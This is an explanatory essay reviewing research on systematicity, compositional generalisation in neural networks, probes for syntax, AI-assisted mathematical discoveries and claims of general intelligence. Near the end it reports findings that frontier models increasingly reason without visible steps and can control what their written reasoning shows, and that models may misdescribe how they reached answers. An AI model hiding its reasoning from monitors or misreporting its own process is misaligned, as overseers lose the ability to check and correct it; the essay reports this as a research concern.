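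*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) distinguishes behaving systematically from explaining why minds are systematic. For example, a language with two names and one verb might have only four sentences: "Ann sees Ann", "Ann sees Bob", "Bob sees Ann" and "Bob sees Bob". A program that stores these as a list behaves systematically, but the list doesn't explain why every speaker knows all four and nobody knows just three. A rule that allows either name in each position does explain this, because excluding sentences would require an extra condition, such as allowing only Ann to come first, which would make the rule more complicated.

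Psychologists need the explanation. Engineers can manage without it if the machine behaves systematically, but they would like some assurance that it will keep doing so on untested inputs.

### Learning to follow commands

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned the argument into an experiment. They wrote a small grammar that produces 20,910 commands from 13 words, and trained networks to translate each command into a sequence of actions. "Walk twice and jump left", for example, becomes WALK WALK LTURN JUMP. They then tested the networks on commands they had left out of training:

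| Commands left out of training | Best network's score |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| Those that need 24 or more actions | 20.8% |
| Every combination that contains "turn left" | 90.3% |
| Every combination that contains "jump" | 1.2% |

In the last test, the networks had learned that "jump" means JUMP and had learned commands such as "walk twice", "run twice" and "look twice", but they almost never got "jump twice" right. They did much better with "turn left", probably because LTURN also occurs in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left". The networks could recombine pieces that had appeared in many combinations in training, but not a word that had appeared only by itself.

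Six years later, Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, reported that a standard network could pass such tests if it had practised the right skill. They trained a small transformer on 100,000 puzzles, each with its own invented language. Since the words changed their meanings from one puzzle to the next, the network could not memorise them and had to work them out from 14 examples. The test puzzle used words like these:

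| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| dax | red |
| wif | green |
| lug | blue |
| dax fep | red red red |
| wif blicket dax | green red green |
| dax kiki lug | blue red |
| wif blicket dax kiki lug | ? |

"Fep" repeats a colour three times, "blicket" puts one colour on both sides of another, and "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it. The answer is therefore blue, green, red, green. Twenty-five people answered 80.7% of the test questions correctly, and the network answered 82.4% correctly. When the researchers took only the network's top-ranked answers, its best version answered every question correctly.

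The same kind of practice cut the error rate on the "jump" problem to 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for the same network design without the practice. But the network still failed every test that required longer sequences of actions than it had practised. It also resembled people partly because Lake and Baroni had mixed typical human mistakes into the practice answers at about the rate people make them.

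Lake and Baroni concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Goodale and Mascarenhas disagree, because the version of the network that had practised only on correct answers failed on small variations of the original test. It could answer "wif blicket wif kiki wif fep" but often failed when the first word was "dax". Goodale and Mascarenhas also tried 100 random questions in the test language with every assignment of words to colours. The network got 51 questions right under every assignment and 25 under none. Its accuracy on the "dax" question ranged from 16% when the least familiar word stood for yellow to 62% when it stood for green, although a rule about word positions should work equally well for every colour.

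The network had practised with words that repeat a colour two to eight times. It could not learn a word that meant "nine times" or even "once". When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any word for "four times", it could not reliably learn one, although it had practised with words for "three times" and "five times".

In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) found a failure that is harder to blame on unfamiliar material. They retrained the network and gave it examples of two words, one that swaps what is on either side and one that keeps the order. They then asked it questions that used the swapping word, the order-keeping word and the swapping word again. The network got both the inner and outer parts of such a question right 98.8% of the time when asked about them separately.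 It always got the whole question wrong, and about four fifths of its answers would have been right if all three words had been the swapping word.

Willkomm and colleagues point out that nobody has tested people on these harder questions, so we don't know how large the human advantage is. The results do show that a high average score can hide large gaps. Practice also did not guarantee systematic behaviour, whereas a written rule does, at least for the inputs it covers.

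The failures may be weak evidence about today's large models, since this network had only about 1.4 million parameters. It also had to answer without writing out intermediate steps, which could let a model solve the inner part first and then use the result. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) notes that specialised methods had already scored near-perfectly on tests like the one with "jump", though they needed extra training data or designs that nobody had shown to work on a larger scale.

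In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that large language models now show most of the abilities that once seemed to require symbols. About 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 generates have a syntactic structure found nowhere in its training text. They accept that a gap remains, since a misspelling or a change of tone can still alter a model's behaviour. People are not perfectly systematic either. Like language models, they are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion.

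### Grammatical structure inside networks

Fodor and Pylyshyn left open the possibility that a network contains symbols in some form. Researchers look for them with probes, which are small models trained to predict some property of a sentence, such as its grammatical structure, from the numbers inside a network.

In "The keys to the cabinet are rusty", "cabinet" is right next to "are", and "keys" is four words away from it. In a tree that links each word to the one it depends on, the order of distance is reversed. "Keys" is one link from "are", while "cabinet" is three links away, through "to" and "keys". The structural probe, which John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced in 2019, looks for such distances in the network. If *u* and *v* are the lists of numbers that the network has computed for two words, the probe's estimate is

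distance = ‖B(*u* − *v*)‖²

B is a table of numbers that turns each word's list into a position in space. The vertical bars stand for the length of the difference between two positions. Training adjusts B until the squared distances are as close as possible to the number of links. A perfect result for our example could look like this:

| Word | Position |
|---|---|
| are | (0, 0, 0) |
| keys | (1, 0, 0) |
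| to | (1, 1, 0) |
| cabinet | (1, 1, 1) |

The squared distance between two words is the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate. It is 1 for "are" and "keys" and 3 for "are" and "cabinet", the same as their distances in the tree. In real networks the match is approximate, but close enough for researchers to recover much of the tree.

The probe might be picking up something simpler than grammar. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) considers whether the probe's predictions depend on how close together two words are in the sentence or how predictable they are. A network could also contain a tree without using it. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found that how well probes recover the trees does not explain how well models do on grammar tests.

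To find out whether a network uses a structure, researchers have to change that structure and see whether the output changes. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, did this with GPT-2's attention heads. An attention head is a part of a transformer that combines information from the current word and earlier ones, weighting some more than others. Four of GPT-2's heads tend to give the most weight to a verb's subject when the model processes the verb. In sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", Timkey and Linzen forced these heads to use only "bed" at the verb. If the heads determine what GPT-2 treats as the subject, it should then give "made" a higher probability than "blooming" as the next word.

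They measured the preference on a scale where 1 means that GPT-2 behaves as it does after "The flower is", and 0 means that it behaves as it does after "The bed is":

σ = (P − P_bed) / (P_flower − P_bed)

Here P is the probability of "blooming" when the only choices are "blooming" and "made". Suppose P is 90% after "The flower is", 10% after "The bed is" and 85% after the full phrase. Then σ is 0.75/0.8, or about 0.94, which was also the average Timkey and Linzen found before the change. Afterwards the average was 0.72, so GPT-2 still mostly treated the flower as the subject. By this measure, the effect was not significantly larger than when they changed four other heads chosen at random. A second measure, based on the probabilities of all possible next words, did show a somewhat larger effect. The four heads follow the grammar, but GPT-2 evidently has other ways to identify the subject.

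McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, found much stronger effects by changing a network's internal states throughout. They tested an idea that one of them, Paul Smolensky, had developed in answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Suppose a network stores "cats" as (1, 0) and "dogs" as (0, 1). If it simply adds them, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both give (1, 1), and the difference in meaning is lost. Smolensky's solution is to give each role its own list of numbers as well, and to multiply every number for the word by every number for its role. With (1, 0) for the subject and (0, 1) for the object, "cats chase dogs" becomes

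| | Subject | Object |
|---|---|---|
| **cats** | 1 | 0 |
| **dogs** | 0 | 1 |

In "dogs chase cats", the ones and zeros change places. The two sentences have different totals but consist of the same words and roles, as Fodor and Pylyshyn required.

McCoy and colleagues fitted a formula of this kind to the internal states of GPT-OSS, a language model from OpenAI, while it did arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar exercises. When they replaced the model's states for the input with those the formula produced, its accuracy fell by no more than 2.4 percentage points on any task. They could also change one part of the input within the model's internal states. In one test, they gave GPT-OSS −2 + 3 × −4, which equals −14, and replaced the 3 with an 8 in its internal states. It answered −34, the value of −2 + 8 × −4. In another, they moved "polite" from the object to the subject of "The economists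 stopped the polite tourists", and the model behaved as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the model responded as predicted 90% of the time.

The edits worked much less well when they changed a word's role only in that word's states. Information about structure seems to be spread over the states for many words, which may be why redirecting four attention heads had so little effect on GPT-2.

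These experiments are good evidence that training can produce something like symbols without anyone building them in, but they don't support Merge in particular, because many theories of grammar have words and roles, and the researchers chose the list of roles themselves. They also examined the states of seven language models at the full stop after a sentence, and found that these states matched word order better than grammatical roles.

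*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) looks for "phases", the roughly clause-sized steps in which Merge builds a sentence in Chomsky's theory. Its causal test swaps some of a network's internal activity and measures how the distances between words change in later layers. This can show how the network builds its internal states, but not whether phases affect what it writes.

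Chomsky sees no conflict between transformers and Merge. In *Syntax-semantics interface* (2023), Marcolli, Berwick and Chomsky treat the search for syntax in attention heads as an inverse problem, which means working out a cause from its effects. People who have grammar wrote the training text, so a network trained on it may carry traces of their grammar. This is plausible, but it also means that we can't tell from finding grammar in a network whether Merge produced it. Griffiths and colleagues make the related argument that symbols describe the problem a speaker or a network has to solve, while networks better explain how either one solves it.

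Language models can also analyse sentences as a linguist does. In *Large Linguistic Models* (2025), Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes asked several models to draw syntactic trees, explain ambiguities and identify clauses nested inside other clauses. They also invented languages and asked the models to work out their sound rules, which the models could not have found in a textbook. OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem in steps before answering, did far better than the others. The best models can now explain the rules of English syntax, although Chomsky and colleagues wrote in 2023 that programs like ChatGPT could not. A good analysis of a sentence does not show how the model itself processed it.

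### The mathematical discoveries of 2026

Chomsky and colleagues also claimed that such programs would always make "superficial and dubious" predictions, and contrasted them with scientists who look for improbable theories. Mathematics is a good place to test this claim, because one can check a proof without knowing how its author found it.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid of 100 points with a spacing of one unit has 180 such pairs. A large grid can do better if the points are closer together. If one unit equals √65 grid steps, a point well inside the grid has 16 others at that distance instead of 4, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². With still better choices of spacing for larger grids, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that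 for any fixed ε above 0, the number of pairs is less than *n*¹⁺ᵋ once *n* is large enough.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, May 2026). A system that could only repeat the most common opinion in its training text would presumably have agreed with Erdős that the conjecture was true.

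The Jacobian conjecture is about maps made of polynomials, such as

(*x*, *y*) → (*x* + *y*², *y*)

The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks a small region around each point. For this map it is 1 everywhere, so areas stay the same. Another polynomial map, (*u*, *v*) → (*u* − *v*², *v*), reverses it. The Jacobian conjecture was that if a polynomial map's determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, some polynomial map reverses it. By July 2026 a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. One can check such a counterexample by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output, since no map can then recover the input. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample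 is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

Both results contradict the prediction that the systems' output would be dubious and superficial, since it included a verified proof and solutions to problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. They also show that a probabilistic system can reach conclusions that seemed improbable.

The mathematical results are weaker evidence about explanation. A proof gives reasons, and mathematicians can follow the argument that disproves Erdős's conjecture. But a counterexample may give very little insight, because someone can check every line of the calculation without learning why the map works or how anyone could have thought of it. The essay's example of an explanation, that an apple falls because of gravity, also involves a cause. Mathematics has no causes of that kind, so these results don't test whether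 a model can find one.

### Rules that check and networks that propose

Supporters of hybrid AI such as Gary Marcus can point out that AI mathematics often relies on a proof checker. Lean, the best known, requires every step of a proof to be written in a formal language. A small core program then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. People wrote those rules, so Lean is fully rule-based. Developers can also train a network on the results of Lean's checks, so that the rules help the network learn.

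But Lean's rules permit an unlimited number of correct but pointless proofs, just as a grammar permits endless pointless sentences. Something else has to choose which theorem to try and which steps might lead to it, and in AI systems this is increasingly a trained network. People did not write the discoveries into the rules, and they could verify both the unit distance disproof and the Jacobian counterexample themselves. The record therefore supports a hybrid, in which a network proposes ideas and rules are used to check them, rather than the top-down programme, in which people write down the knowledge that produces the ideas. Lean's rules also come from logic, not generative grammar.

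### Explaining the world and reporting one's own reasoning

A language model could correctly predict that a cracked support will make a bridge collapse and still give a wrong explanation of how it reached that conclusion, because the explanation is also generated text. If someone asks how it added 36 and 59, its answer may describe carrying the one because people usually describe addition that way, regardless of how it calculated the sum. A rule-based program has an advantage here because it can accurately list every rule it applied. Oceanit's promise that NoME will answer "why" relies on this advantage.

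Models that write out their reasoning before they answer seemed to offer a partial solution, since people can read the steps. But in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. It says other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning for overseeing models. Research like McCoy and colleagues' may eventually help, because it tests a description of a model's workings by changing them and observing the result, but so far it covers only simple exercises.

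The advantage of written rules is smaller in large systems. Nobody can read a list of a billion steps, and when a grammar uses statistics to choose among thousands of analyses, the only reason available for the choice is a number. People are also poor at describing how their own minds work, including the grammar they use, so a machine that cannot accurately report its reasoning may still be intelligent, but it is harder to trust with important decisions.

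### The claim that general intelligence has arrived

In February 2026 *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California, San Diego. They argue that current language models already have general intelligence by any reasonable standard. They take general intelligence to mean competence in many fields. In their view, it does not require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no person has either, or require a machine to work as people do. We attribute intelligence to other people because of what they say and do, without inspecting their brains, and Chen and colleagues think we should judge machines by similar evidence.

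By this standard, reasoning and explanation clearly do not need built-in rules, because nobody built a grammar or a theory of reasoning into these models. The mathematical discoveries that followed within months strengthened the case for the models' ability. But by design, the argument does not cover whether the models resemble the human mind, so it cannot refute Chomsky's claim that language models explain nothing about people.

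Critics such as Marcus argue that a system can do well on tests and still lack general intelligence if it is unreliable on unfamiliar problems. This is a reasonable worry, since in the command experiments a network that matched people on average failed when one word changed. But critics need to apply the same standard to people, who also make strange mistakes outside their own fields. A fair comparison would vary familiar tasks the way Goodale and Mascarenhas varied their puzzles, and give every variation to both people and current models.
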